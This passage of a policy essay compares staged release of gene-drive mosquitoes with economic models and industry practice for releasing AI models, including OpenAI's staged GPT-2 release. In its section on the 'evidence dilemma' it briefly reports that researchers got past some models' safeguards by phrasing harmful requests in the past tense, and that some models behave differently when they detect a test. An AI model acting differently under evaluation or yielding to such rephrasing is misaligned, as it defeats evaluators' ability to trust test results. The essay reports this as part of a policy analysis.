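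In Noble and colleagues' simulations, resistance usually came too late to prevent a large temporary spread, although some researchers had suggested that it would stop drives from invading wild populations and might even serve as a safeguard for experiments. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) lists resistance among the main shortcomings of drives that copy themselves in this way. But to keep the average peak below 10 per cent in the simulations, more than half of the gene copies had to be resistant before the release. A survey of wild flour beetles had found about 10 per cent. Reduced fitness among carriers also gave limited protection. At a P of 0.5, the drive could reduce its carriers' offspring by up to 20 per cent before the average peak fell below 30 per cent.

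The effects of local ecology are less certain. Noble and colleagues did not account for crowding, the local environment or some wild insects' reluctance to mate with laboratory strains. They also acknowledged that a drive meant to suppress a population might wipe out the local insects before any carrier reached the next place. Their results therefore do not apply directly to the *doublesex* drive.

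These doubts do little to reassure a regulator who needs containment, because the drive might still spread. A drive stopped by resistance also would not control malaria for long, so developers try to prevent resistance. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes a newer Target Malaria drive, published in December 2025, that produces mostly male offspring. It eliminated caged populations without generating resistance.

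How much an escape matters depends on the drive's purpose. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, discuss New Zealand's plan to eliminate its possums, which are pests there but native to Australia. A possum drive that reached Australia could be a disaster. Malaria researchers, by contrast, want to reach wild mosquitoes across whole regions, and Noble and colleagues consider malaria prevention one of the best uses for self-propagating drives. But an early escape could still bring the drive to neighbouring countries before they had agreed to it and before anyone knew its effects.

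### Phased testing

*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (US National Academies, 2016) adapted earlier WHO guidance into a pathway for testing gene drives. WHO updated its own pathway in *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021). The two pathways use much the same four phases, and both resemble the EU's step-by-step rule for GM crops. The table also shows how easily researchers could withdraw a self-sustaining drive.

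| Phase | Setting | What researchers hope to learn | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory and indoor cages | Whether the drive works, stays stable over generations and harms its carriers | Easy: kill the colony |
| 2 | Large outdoor cages, or an isolated site such as an island | How the insects behave in natural conditions, and effects on selected other species | Easy from cages, doubtful from an island |
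| 3 | A series of open releases | Spread, effects on disease and effects on the ecosystem | Probably impossible once the drive is established |
| 4 | Public health use, with monitoring | Whether the benefits last, and any unexpected harm | Probably impossible |

The Academies begin with a planning phase, in which researchers decide what would count as success. In their hypothetical example, the drive must reach more than 95 per cent of the target species and cut its numbers by more than 60 per cent within a year. In an ordinary staged trial, researchers would stop if they missed such a target. But if a self-sustaining drive cut mosquito numbers by only 30 per cent, it would remain in the wild after researchers had judged it a failure.

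For phase 2, the Academies suggest trapping or insecticide if researchers have to stop the trial. These methods could work inside a screened enclosure. After an open release, researchers would have to kill nearly every carrier, because Noble and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen survivors could start the spread again.

The Academies noted that gene drives fit poorly with rules based on containment. They still concluded that carefully controlled field trials could go ahead, as Offord reported in *National Academies Recommend Field Trials for Gene Drives*. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, James, Collins and colleagues (2018) doubted that researchers could clearly separate the phases that follow laboratory work. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* describes similar later guidance, which treats the field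 testing of self-sustaining drives as "a continuum of expanding releases" and therefore puts more weight on laboratory safety tests and on risk assessment before any field study.

This is more realistic, but it gives up much of the protection of a staged trial. Researchers can choose whether to release more mosquitoes, but they cannot stop the drive from spreading while they wait for results.

Spread also makes the trial harder to interpret. The best way to measure an effect on malaria is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers release modified mosquitoes in randomly chosen villages and compare malaria there with malaria in other villages. If the drive reaches the comparison villages, the difference between the groups shrinks even when the drive is working. Researchers could choose villages further apart or measure the effect before the drive reaches the comparison villages, but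 they would then have less chance of seeing slow changes.

Scientists have proposed recalling a drive by releasing a second one, called a reversal drive, to overwrite it. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that this can work, but it would leave CRISPR components in the wild population and so could not restore the original mosquitoes. Developers could instead release mosquitoes with natural or engineered resistance to the drive. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* describes these options as theoretical possibilities for later laboratory work. Each option requires another release, which could fail in the field. In their *Gene Drive Briefing Slides* (2017), the Academies advise against relying on a reversal drive alone.

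### Drives that limit themselves

Other designs would make the release temporary or local. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* lists two. In a split drive, the parts needed to cut DNA are in different places in the genome, and at least one of them is inherited in the ordinary way. In a daisy-chain drive, each part helps the next to spread, but nothing helps the first. As the first part becomes rare, the second loses its advantage, and so on along the chain. If a part that nothing helps to spread reduces its carriers' offspring by 10 per cent, it falls to about an eighth of its starting frequency in 20 generations.

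Champer and colleagues studied drives that spread only above a threshold frequency. These drives disable an essential gene and carry a working replacement, so offspring that inherit the damage without the replacement die. If the threshold is 30 per cent, releasing enough drive-carrying mosquitoes to reach 50 per cent in one valley would establish the drive there, but the drive would die out in the next valley if only a few carriers migrated. Researchers might be able to reverse the release by adding enough ordinary mosquitoes to push the drive back below its threshold.

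In *Economic issues to consider for gene drives*, Mitchell, Brown and McRoberts (2017) pointed out that self-limiting drives also suit private companies better. Customers would need repeated releases, whereas a company would have to earn its whole return on a self-sustaining drive from one release. Companies might also lobby for strict containment rules to keep competitors out. Developing self-sustaining drives would then fall mainly to governments and charities. They also warned that self-limiting designs still had technical problems and were unproven in realistic ecological conditions.

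Self-limiting drives improve *c*, but they may reduce *d*. If a self-limiting mosquito carries the same modification as the full drive, a trial could show whether the modified insects survive, mate with wild ones and transmit less malaria. It could also reveal harm to local predators. The trial would provide much weaker evidence about how resistance evolves over many years, or what happens when a mosquito species becomes rare across half a continent. A trial that suppresses mosquitoes in one valley may underestimate the full drive's effects, because mosquitoes from outside keep moving in.

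Partial evidence could still be useful. With the numbers in the invented example, a trial certain to stay contained is better than immediate release if it has more than a one-in-six chance of detecting the harm. A self-limiting trial might well exceed that chance for local harms. For harms that appear only after years of wide spread, its chance of detection could be close to zero, in which case finding no harm should hardly change a regulator's mind.

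### Burkina Faso and the international debate

Target Malaria began with a much more modest release, of GM males in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, in July 2019. The males were sterile and had no drive, so the modification could not outlast them. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes a very small, single release to build local capacity for later trials. The researchers marked the males before releasing them and later recaptured some. Franck Yao and colleagues reported that the GM males had lower survival and moved less than their unmodified siblings.

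This was a useful first step because the researchers found, at little risk, that the modification weakened males, a flaw that can ruin a later programme. It could not provide evidence about how a drive spreads.

In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government suspended Target Malaria's project, and it later terminated it. The government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that it had followed national law since 2012. Irreversibility is a weak objection to releasing sterile males, because they cannot reproduce. But the project's earlier steps were preparation for a gene drive, and a government that would never accept a drive has less reason to host them. Sovereignty is also a serious concern when one country's decision could change its neighbours' mosquitoes.

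Work continues in Uganda, where researchers are studying another GM mosquito line without a drive, which produces more males. Target Malaria is also surveying mosquitoes and their environment in Ghana. It hopes to begin field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes by 2030 in an African country with malaria. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate genetic control of pests.

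International bodies have so far declined to impose a general halt. At their October 2025 congress, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a "precautionary pause" on releasing genetically modified wild organisms by one vote. They then adopted case-by-case assessment with 88 per cent in favour, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the group's work, under the UN's biodiversity convention, on voluntary guidance for assessing gene-drive mosquitoes. In October 2026 the convention's members adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*.

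Voluntary guidance leaves each government to decide whether to release a self-sustaining drive, although the drive may spread into other countries. If any one of several neighbouring countries can release a drive, the region faces the same unilateralist's curse as New Zealand did with the rabbit virus.

### Deaths during the delay

A brief search found no option-value or value-of-information study of gene drives. The nearest work covers narrower questions. Lacy, Schaefer and colleagues (2021) combined a malaria model with an economic one and found substantial health benefits from GM mosquitoes where transmission is low. Mitchell and colleagues considered markets, side effects and public attitudes, and recommended moving forward with flexible regulation while researchers resolve the main uncertainties. Their advice is sensible for laboratory work and self-limiting drives, but flexible rules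 are of little use once a self-sustaining drive has spread.

Target Malaria's *The potential of gene drives in control malaria* (2024) reports modelling in which adding drives to a vaccine and improved bed nets averts at least 60 per cent more clinical cases. In the modelling, drives would have to reach four mosquito species to cut malaria by 90 per cent across West Africa. The model predicts that mosquito numbers would fall by about 72 to 92 per cent and that no species would disappear permanently. These predictions come from an organisation that develops drives and has concentrated its cage work on one of the four species.

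An invented calculation shows what delay could cost. Suppose that a finished drive has an even chance of working and would then prevent a fifth of malaria deaths. At the 2024 death toll, a year's delay costs

0.5 × 0.2 × 610,000 = 61,000 lives

on average. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious permanent fault. For example, malaria might return after the drive failed, when people had lost their immunity. If a further year of contained research has a 50 per cent chance of finding such a fault, the year has a 5 per cent chance of preventing the damage. Counting only deaths, the delay is worthwhile if the fault would cost more than 61,000 ÷ 0.05, or about 1.2 million lives. If the research has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the fault, the figure rises to about 12 million.

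The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on what researchers do with the time. The calculation also applies only to a drive that is ready for use, and none is yet. Until one is, regulators can let cage studies and self-limiting trials continue without adding to the delay. Meanwhile, better bed nets, vaccines and drugs can save lives, which would also leave fewer deaths for a drive to prevent.

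## Economic models of AI release: learning in the laboratory or by adoption

Delaying a gene drive makes sense only if contained research can find its faults. Economists who write about artificial intelligence (AI) must likewise consider whether research on AI models can find their faults. In March 2023 an open letter from computer scientists and AI developers asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Economists soon began to model whether delay would help. Their answers depend largely on how they assume society learns about AI's harms.

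### Learning that takes only time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that the use of ChatGPT in secondary schools may be impossible to reverse.

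Let *m* be the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. Each quiet year lowers *m*, by Bayes' rule:

d*m*/d*t* = −λ*m*(1 − *m*).

If *m* starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years on average (λ = 0.05), *m* falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and 8 per cent after 20. The equation has no term for how many sectors use the technology, so learning is passive.

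A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, decides separately for each sector. Let O and N be the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at rates *g* and G. The discount rate is *r*, the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η, and the damage is δ times N. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well and damage is at least as large as output, a sector should adopt when

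N − O > *m*λη × [O/(*r* − *g*) + (δ − 1)N/(*r* − G)].

The left-hand side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, *m*λη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The term in square brackets is what the sector would then permanently lose, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first. Others follow as *m* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

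Faster growth can slow adoption, because damage grows along with the technology's abilities. A better language model, for example, can also write better disinformation. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent a year for ever has a present value of $71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the present value is $500. A short delay forgoes only the extra output the sector would have gained in the meantime.

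In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. They set *m* initially at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The table gives the results of their formula for the years in between.

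| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors adopting, 2.6 per cent growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

With faster growth, the first sectors adopt sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the more dangerous ones adopt much later. This result is fragile because it holds only when the growth rate is close to the discount rate, as 3.8 per cent is to 4. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years with slow growth and 32 with fast growth, so faster growth speeds adoption. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds adoption if the damage does not increase with the technology's quality. The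 case for gradual adoption is therefore stronger than the case for adopting more slowly when progress is fast.

The learning assumption matters more. In the slow-growth example, nobody uses the technology for 18 years, yet the planner's estimate of the risk falls from 20 to 9 per cent because no disaster has happened. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for an AI model's ability to help with cyberattacks, which researchers can test directly, but much less so for their own example of schools, because nobody can learn how years of using a chatbot affect pupils unless some pupils use one.

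If people could learn only from use, *m* would stay at 20 per cent and the first sector would wait 37 years to adopt under the same rule. The rule would also be wrong, because it ignores the value of letting a few sectors adopt early to learn from their use. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest such experiments as a topic for future work.

Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct this, but the right tax differs between sectors. A single tax rate delays adoption in every sector without changing the order in which sectors adopt, and that order may be wrong. Spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for a democracy, so one of the most harmful uses might be adopted first.

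Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors where the potential damage is below some limit may adopt freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation in their model. The rule determines which sectors wait but does not help produce evidence, because in this model evidence arrives with or without the rule.

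### When adoption provides the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how widely to release AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, with probability *m*, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the planner releases AI at a share *x* of full scale in the first period and it is harmful, evidence of harm appears with probability *x*. If none appears, the probability of harm falls to

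*m*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *mx*).

The values *b* = 10, *d* = 30 and *m* = 0.3, with no discounting, are those of the invented two-period example, so the results are directly comparable. The planner is optimistic if *b* exceeds *md*, which here means that *m* is below one-third.

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. If D is the weight on the second period, an optimistic planner's expected total is

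*x*(*b* − *md*) + D[(*b* − *md*) + *mx*(*d* − *b*)].

The last term is the loss avoided by withdrawing AI once harm is discovered. The coefficient of *x* is positive, so the planner should release AI fully.

A pessimist, who would otherwise never release AI, may also release it fully in order to learn. The release is worth *b* − *md* in the first period and D(1 − *m*)*b* in the second, when AI stays in use only if it is harmless. The sum is positive if

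*m* < (1 + D)*b*/(*d* + D*b*).

With these numbers, the limit is 0.5. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the planner's total gives a plus sign. The minus sign would raise the limit to 1, so a planner certain of harm would be indifferent about releasing AI, even though releasing it would lose 20.

If the planner cannot withdraw AI, finding harm helps only with the part of the economy that has not yet adopted it. The expected total becomes

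*x*(*b* − *md*) + D[(*b* − *md*) + *mx*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*)].

A larger release is more likely to reveal harm but leaves less to protect. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *md*)/[2D*m*(*d* − *b*)],

unless this exceeds one, in which case full release is best. In the example, the planner should release AI at 58 per cent of full scale, for a total of 3.04, compared with 2 for full release. The draft's printed formula gives 67 per cent instead, a small error, since that release is worth 3.00.

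The draft also overstates how pessimistic a planner can be and still release AI that it cannot withdraw. For these values of *b*, *d* and D, its formula puts the limit at a probability of 0.43. But never releasing AI is worth zero, and even the best positive release is worth less than that above a probability of about 0.38. At 0.4, for example, the best positive release covers 37.5 per cent of full scale and loses 0.88 on average.

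The best release drops from about 41 per cent of full scale just below the corrected limit to zero just above it. A cautious planner in this model never chooses a small trial, because a tenth of full use has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing harm. A trial of that size is the weak trial in the invented example, worth 1.64.

Gans compares learning by adoption with lab learning, in which evidence of harm appears with a fixed probability regardless of how many people use AI. His table shows how each kind of learning changes the planner's incentive to release AI in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn.

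| How evidence arrives | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through adoption | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The entries describe incentives, which may not change the planner's decision. In the example, if AI cannot be withdrawn and a laboratory finds harm with probability *v*, waiting is worth 1 + 6*v*. An optimist should still release AI fully unless *v* exceeds one-sixth. Laboratory work does better than the best irreversible release once *v* passes about 0.34, so even a mediocre laboratory may be a better source of evidence than the public when the public cannot stop using the product. The pessimist's reason to speed up disappears above the corrected limit of 0.38.

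Gans (2025), the published version of the draft, has the same title and main conclusions, which still hold after the draft's formulas are corrected. Learning by adoption generally favours earlier release, especially if the release is reversible.

How much laboratory tests can reveal depends on the harm. Gans thinks they work best when a product behaves the same way in use as in the test, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have much broader effects once everybody uses it. Tests can also make a harmless product look bad. Generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so demotivate them at first, but give them new ways to learn in the longer run.

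Gans also considers spending to limit the damage, for example on cybersecurity or trusted sources of information. When learning comes from a reversible release, such spending reduces the value of learning, because there is less harm to avoid. Cutting *d* from 30 to 20 in the example halves the gain from discovering harm, from 6 to 3. He also recommends public funding for different AI designs, since a regulator who finds that the dominant design is harmful can abandon it more easily if an alternative exists.

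### Limited tests and hidden beliefs

A regulatory sandbox, in the usual sense, falls between the laboratory and full adoption. It lets firms try new products under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of its rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) traces the idea to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened the first one in 2016 for financial products. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

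Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, model such a limited release. A developer first gives its product to *n* users. The chance that this produces information about the product's harms is

(*n*/K)^*a*, up to a maximum of 1.

K is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and *a* is between zero and one. The formula is a version of Fisher and Hanemann's "information production function". A low *a* means the first few users provide most of the information. If K is the whole population, a test on 1 per cent of it has a 10 per cent chance of giving an answer when *a* is 0.5, and a 63 per cent chance when *a* is 0.1.

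The best size of test follows from these two numbers. Take the invented example with a 40 per cent chance of harm, so that full use loses 2 per period on average, and suppose that the regulator can withdraw the product. Learning the truth is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the regulator can then release the product if it is harmless. A test on a share *s* of the population is worth

6*s*^*a* − 2*s*.

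If *a* is 0.5, the best test covers everybody. It covers 53 per cent of people if *a* is 0.2 and 26 per cent if *a* is 0.1. If testing 1 per cent of the population were enough to give a conclusive answer, the best test would cover only 1 per cent for all three values of *a*. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release in April 2026, as an example of this kind of test.

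An unregulated developer would test on too many people and later release some products that do more harm than good, because it ignores most of the harm to others. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to that harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this tax works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs.

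Suppose full release would earn a developer €10 million. The regulator expects it to cause €12 million of harm to other people, but the developer expects only €6 million. If the tax is due after the harm happens, the developer expects to pay €6 million and keep €4 million, so it releases the product even though the regulator expects society to lose. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

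The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of €12 million in advance. That stops an immediate full release, but the developer still tests on too many people, because it expects good results and so values them more highly. With *a* at 0.5, a developer who expects 1.5 times as much gain from the information wants a test 2.25 times as large, unless that exceeds K. A surcharge could correct this, but the right amount depends on what the developer believes, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A single rate for all developers leaves some tests too large and others too small.

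Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is a rule with two stages:

- At the start, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise it caps the number of users at the best size for a test.
- After the test, it updates its estimate of the harm and either approves the product for everybody or orders its withdrawal.

The cap works because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator does, so all of them test on exactly the permitted number, and the regulator doesn't need to ask what they believe. A tax could have the same effect if it took all of a developer's revenue for exceeding the cap, so the result supports a hard limit over a constant tax per user.

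The rule is best only under the regulator's own estimate of the risks, which Guerreiro and colleagues also use to measure welfare. If the developer's optimism is justified, the cap delays a good product. The regulator also has to know K and *a* before the test, so Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible releases only briefly, as a special case in which the second period has no weight and the regulator allows products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. In the original example, with a 30 per cent chance of harm, this rule leads to an irreversible full release worth 2, although a good irreversible trial at one-tenth scale was worth 6.5. The special case therefore omits whether to take a small irreversible step before a large one, which is the most important choice for a technology that cannot be recalled.

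### Limits that change with the regulator's evidence

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, everybody sees the test results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead assumes that the developer learns privately as it develops or deploys the technology. The regulator does not know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly. The paper treats each advance as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. It then looks for the rule that does best in the worst case, across all the ways the developer might learn.

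The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far the developer may go. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra to go further, so its decision to stop depends only on what it has learned. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if it learns something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. But the developer may want to continue when the regulator would want it to stop, so the rule also needs a limit.

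Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 10 and may do damage of 30, of which the developer bears half. The regulator wants to continue only if the probability of harm is below one-third, but the developer will continue if it is below two-thirds. Both initially put the probability at 50 per cent. If the technology is dangerous, the developer's private tests have a 20 per cent chance of showing it each year. After one, two and three years without bad news, the developer's estimate falls to 44, 39 and 34 per cent. The developer's growing confidence is justified, but a regulator with the same information would still want it to stop, because the estimate remains above one-third.

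Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that without a hard limit, for example under a constant tax on each advance, weak optimism can lead to losses of any size in the worst case. It arises most naturally when harms are rare and extreme, such as pandemics or market crashes, because a long quiet period makes everybody more confident.

A fixed limit would also hold back safe technologies, so Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a regulator that learns too. They find that the best limit changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change, even if the developer becomes more confident. In practice, a regulator that can't test an AI model independently has little basis for changing the limit.

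### Harms that appear late or affect few users

All of these models make it fairly easy to learn from a period without visible harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is equally likely to strike in any year, so even the first year without one is evidence of safety. If a harm takes at least ten years to develop, the first ten years without visible harm provide no information. The planner should still put the risk at 20 per cent after those ten years, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives 13. If the ten years begin only when people start using the technology, waiting without using it provides no information either.

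When harms emerge late, a small difference in the initial estimate of risk can determine whether Gans's planner should release AI fully or never release it. Suppose the chance of harm is 30 per cent and the planner cannot withdraw AI. If only half of the harms that a release would eventually reveal come to light before the second decision, the best release rises from 58 to 67 per cent of full scale. If no more than a sixth do, the planner should release AI fully, because holding back is less useful when the evidence is poor and the technology still looks beneficial on average. At a 35 per cent chance of harm, the planner should release AI at 46 per cent of full scale if the evidence is good, but never release it if fewer than about 42 per cent of harms come to light in time.

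Guerreiro and colleagues allow short-run and long-run harm to differ, but they assume that the difference averages out to zero, so a test is as likely to overstate the long-run harm as to understate it. Harms that build up slowly break this assumption, because early results nearly always understate them. If a product brings a benefit of 10 and eventually does damage of 12, but only half of the damage appears during the test, the regulator sees damage of 6 and approves the product. Testing on more people would make the regulator more confident in that figure without correcting it.

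More users do help reveal rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a test with 30,000 users has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery equals the share of full use. For a product with 100 million potential users, that would put the chance at 0.03 per cent, which is far too low. His advice to release AI to more than half of its potential users should therefore not be taken literally for such harms. However, someone still has to notice a case and trace it to the product, and a single case among 30,000 people might look like an accident.

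Other harms appear only when most people use a product. An AI model might change how a whole electorate gets its news, or lead thousands of firms to make the same mistake at the same time. A small test reveals almost nothing about such harms, and the chance of learning about them rises steeply only near full scale. In Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the first few users are always the most informative, so some testing is always worthwhile when full release looks too risky. If a harm appears only at scale, a small test may not be worth running.

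The regulator in their model also knows whether a test was informative. If it wasn't, the regulator keeps its original estimate of the risk and does not approve a product it had thought too risky. In practice, regulators seldom know whether a test was informative, and a clean result may mean only that the test was weak.

Adaptive limits do not remove this difficulty. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule guards against the developer's optimism, but a regulator can become too optimistic for the same reason. If a harm takes two years to appear, the regulator should not raise the limit after six months without seeing it, whether the test had a thousand users or a million. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance how long each stage should last, as well as how many people may take part.

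## Limited releases of AI models in practice

In the economists' models, a regulator decides how many people may use a new AI system and for how long. In practice, the companies that build AI systems make most of these decisions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to leap from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could have practised for such a leap only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe, and so holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Sam Altman, its chief executive, went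 further in a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues. He accepted that some long-term risks are real but hard to imagine precisely, and said "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

This argument works only if the next system resembles the current one. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a new model has a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked, experience with the predecessor would not have revealed the danger.

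It also matters whether the company can fix what goes wrong. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, recommends looking for reliable laboratory tests when a release cannot be undone. Altman's "only way" does not distinguish between releases that can be undone and those that cannot. A company also earns money from a release, so it has a reason to overestimate how much can be learned only by releasing.

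According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's account, which he said favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be a poor standard for an irreversible release. In the invented two-period example, a full, irreversible release of a technology with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful loses 4 on average, but the standard would allow it because a 40 per cent chance is not incontrovertible evidence. OpenAI does not state such a standard, and says that it may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings.

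### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

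When EU governments waited for evidence about GM beet, the crop stayed out of the fields. But AI companies can generally release a model unless a law stops them, so a government that waits usually lets the release go ahead. Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping options open therefore supports early limits on hard-to-reverse AI releases, though less strongly if the limits themselves would be hard to remove.

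Companies could avoid much of the dilemma if they could get good evidence before release. Bengio and colleagues doubt that current tests provide it, because of an "evaluation gap" between a model's test results and its behaviour in use. Testers cannot think of everything that users will ask. For example, researchers got around some models' safeguards by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some behave differently in the two settings, a problem that did not arise in field trials of GM beet.

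Some of the evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models trained to sound warm, which made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals but scored about as well on standard tests. They infer that some harms surface only in deployment. But the study was itself an experiment, so a better laboratory test could have caught the errors. They also cite a more persuasive medical study, which found unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had done well on standard tests.

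So some use before full release is valuable, but it does not follow that a company has to start with the whole public.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI had built four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and released the smallest first. The table includes scores from a Cornell University survey of how credible people found GPT-2's text.

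| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

These stages limited the model's abilities rather than the number of users. Anyone could download the small version from the first day, and OpenAI could not recall any version after releasing it.

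Many academics thought even this was too cautious. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among language researchers. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

During the nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2 for their own studies. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that people could train the model further to produce extremist propaganda. Cornell's survey found that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

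Researchers with private access made the most worrying finding, which was about propaganda, so it did not depend on releasing the larger versions to the public. Public use mainly revealed benefits, such as tools people built to complete computer code and correct grammar. OpenAI saw some discussion of misuse but found no strong evidence that any had occurred.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the most capable groups, such as those backed by governments, are also the hardest to observe. Text written by GPT-2 was also hard to spot. OpenAI's best detector was about 95 per cent accurate. If one online text in 100 came from the model, and the detector was equally accurate on human and machine writing, only 16 per cent of the texts it flagged would be the model's. A stricter detector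 could still expose a large campaign. One that caught only 1 per cent of machine-written texts but never flagged a human one would have a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 300 machine-written posts.

In August, OpenAI said that misuse of the third version of GPT-2 or a partner's findings could still change its plan for the fourth. But withholding the fourth version was becoming less useful, because students had reproduced GPT-2 and, by November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI released the fourth version partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. New Zealand had faced much the same difficulty because farmers could smuggle in the rabbit virus.

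OpenAI now says it was more cautious with GPT-2 than such a weak model warranted. But it could not have known in February 2019 that the outcome would be mild, and its caution delayed the full release by nine months.

A developer that chooses its own testers may also miss some risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. This could lead to a wider range of uses being tested, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

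### What a developer can withdraw

Since GPT-2, developers have released models in ways that differ greatly in how much they can take back.

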